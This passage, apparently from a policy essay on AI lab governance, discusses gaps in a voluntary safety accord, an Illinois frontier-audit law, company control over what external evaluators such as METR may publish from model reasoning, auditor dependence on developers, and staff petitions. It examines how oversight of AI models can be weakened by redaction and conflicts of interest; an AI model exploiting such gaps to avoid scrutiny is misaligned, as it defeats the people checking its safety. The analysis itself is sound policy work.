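None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, gives anyone the power to stop a release. The internal team has to see that the company fixes problems, but the company could still launch a model the day after the team reports a serious flaw, promising a fix in the next version. The directors could presumably step in, though they may not meet until after the launch. The accord would be much stronger if it barred companies from launching a model while the internal team has an unresolved serious finding, unless a named executive approves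 the launch in writing.

The deadlines don't settle how much the auditor can see, whether anyone outside will read the findings, or whether an employee may speak to the auditor without a manager present. As Stan notes, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then launch several models before the auditor has examined any.

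The accord also has no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the government announced no way of enforcing it. Like the promise to respect a hold in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, the accord will probably last as long as keeping it is worth more to a company than breaking it. Breaking it is more embarrassing because the companies signed publicly.

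Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026, the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. This improves on the accord because a company can't cancel a legally required audit after disliking the last one. An annual audit is too slow to settle an argument about a launch three weeks away, but it could discourage executives from skipping a required test if they expect someone to look for the results.

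### Confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from outsiders. A report on a break-in could teach others how to repeat it, and a model's written reasoning can reveal how the company trained it. Every additional person with access could also leak something.

However, the company usually decides what counts as sensitive. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 excerpts of the models' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100.

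Wijk and colleagues stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a good safeguard if readers trust the investigators. It would be better to agree in advance that the company may remove technical secrets but not conclusions, and to have someone outside the company settle disputes.

Confidentiality rules pose a greater risk to employees. The October dismissals showed that an investigator's contact inside the company can lose their job over how they communicated. An employee who wants outside support therefore needs written permission that says what they may share.

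### Auditors who depend on the company

METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but the investigators used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000 and needed OpenAI's goodwill for future work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time.

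The investigators partly agreed. They wrote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The commenter goes too far, since the investigators criticised the data twice and published a long account of an episode that embarrassed OpenAI. But a commercial auditor that depends on one developer for much of its income would have a stronger reason to soften its criticism, and might not admit doing so.

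Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from another industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

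AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can investigate an advanced model and there is no agreed way to measure whether one is safe. Repeating a sample of each auditor's tests would still be possible.

### When the staff are wrong

Employees who act together can also push a company into a bad decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced out most of the board, whose job was to supervise the chief executive. They may have been right, but many of them also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his removal had put in doubt.

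A long list of signatures can also look like stronger evidence than it is. If 1,000 people sign because they have all read the same leaked transcript, the company has 1,000 reactions to a single piece of evidence. The reasons people don't sign are also hard to infer. By the same rough estimate, about 96% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first evening. Some surely disagreed with it, while others were afraid to sign or hadn't seen it.

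Another difficulty with the Maven protest is that many people think an elected government should decide how its armed forces use technology, and that a few thousand engineers have no special right to obstruct it. The engineers could reply that nobody is obliged to build a weapon. That is a good reason to let them refuse the work themselves, but a weaker reason to forbid the whole company from doing it.

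An executive should therefore consider what the signatories are in a position to know. If 40 engineers write that the company skipped a safety test, they are describing something they saw, and the executive can check it that afternoon. If the same 40 write that the company should leave a market, the executive can judge from their number how damaging it would be to ignore them, but they may know no more about the question than anyone else.
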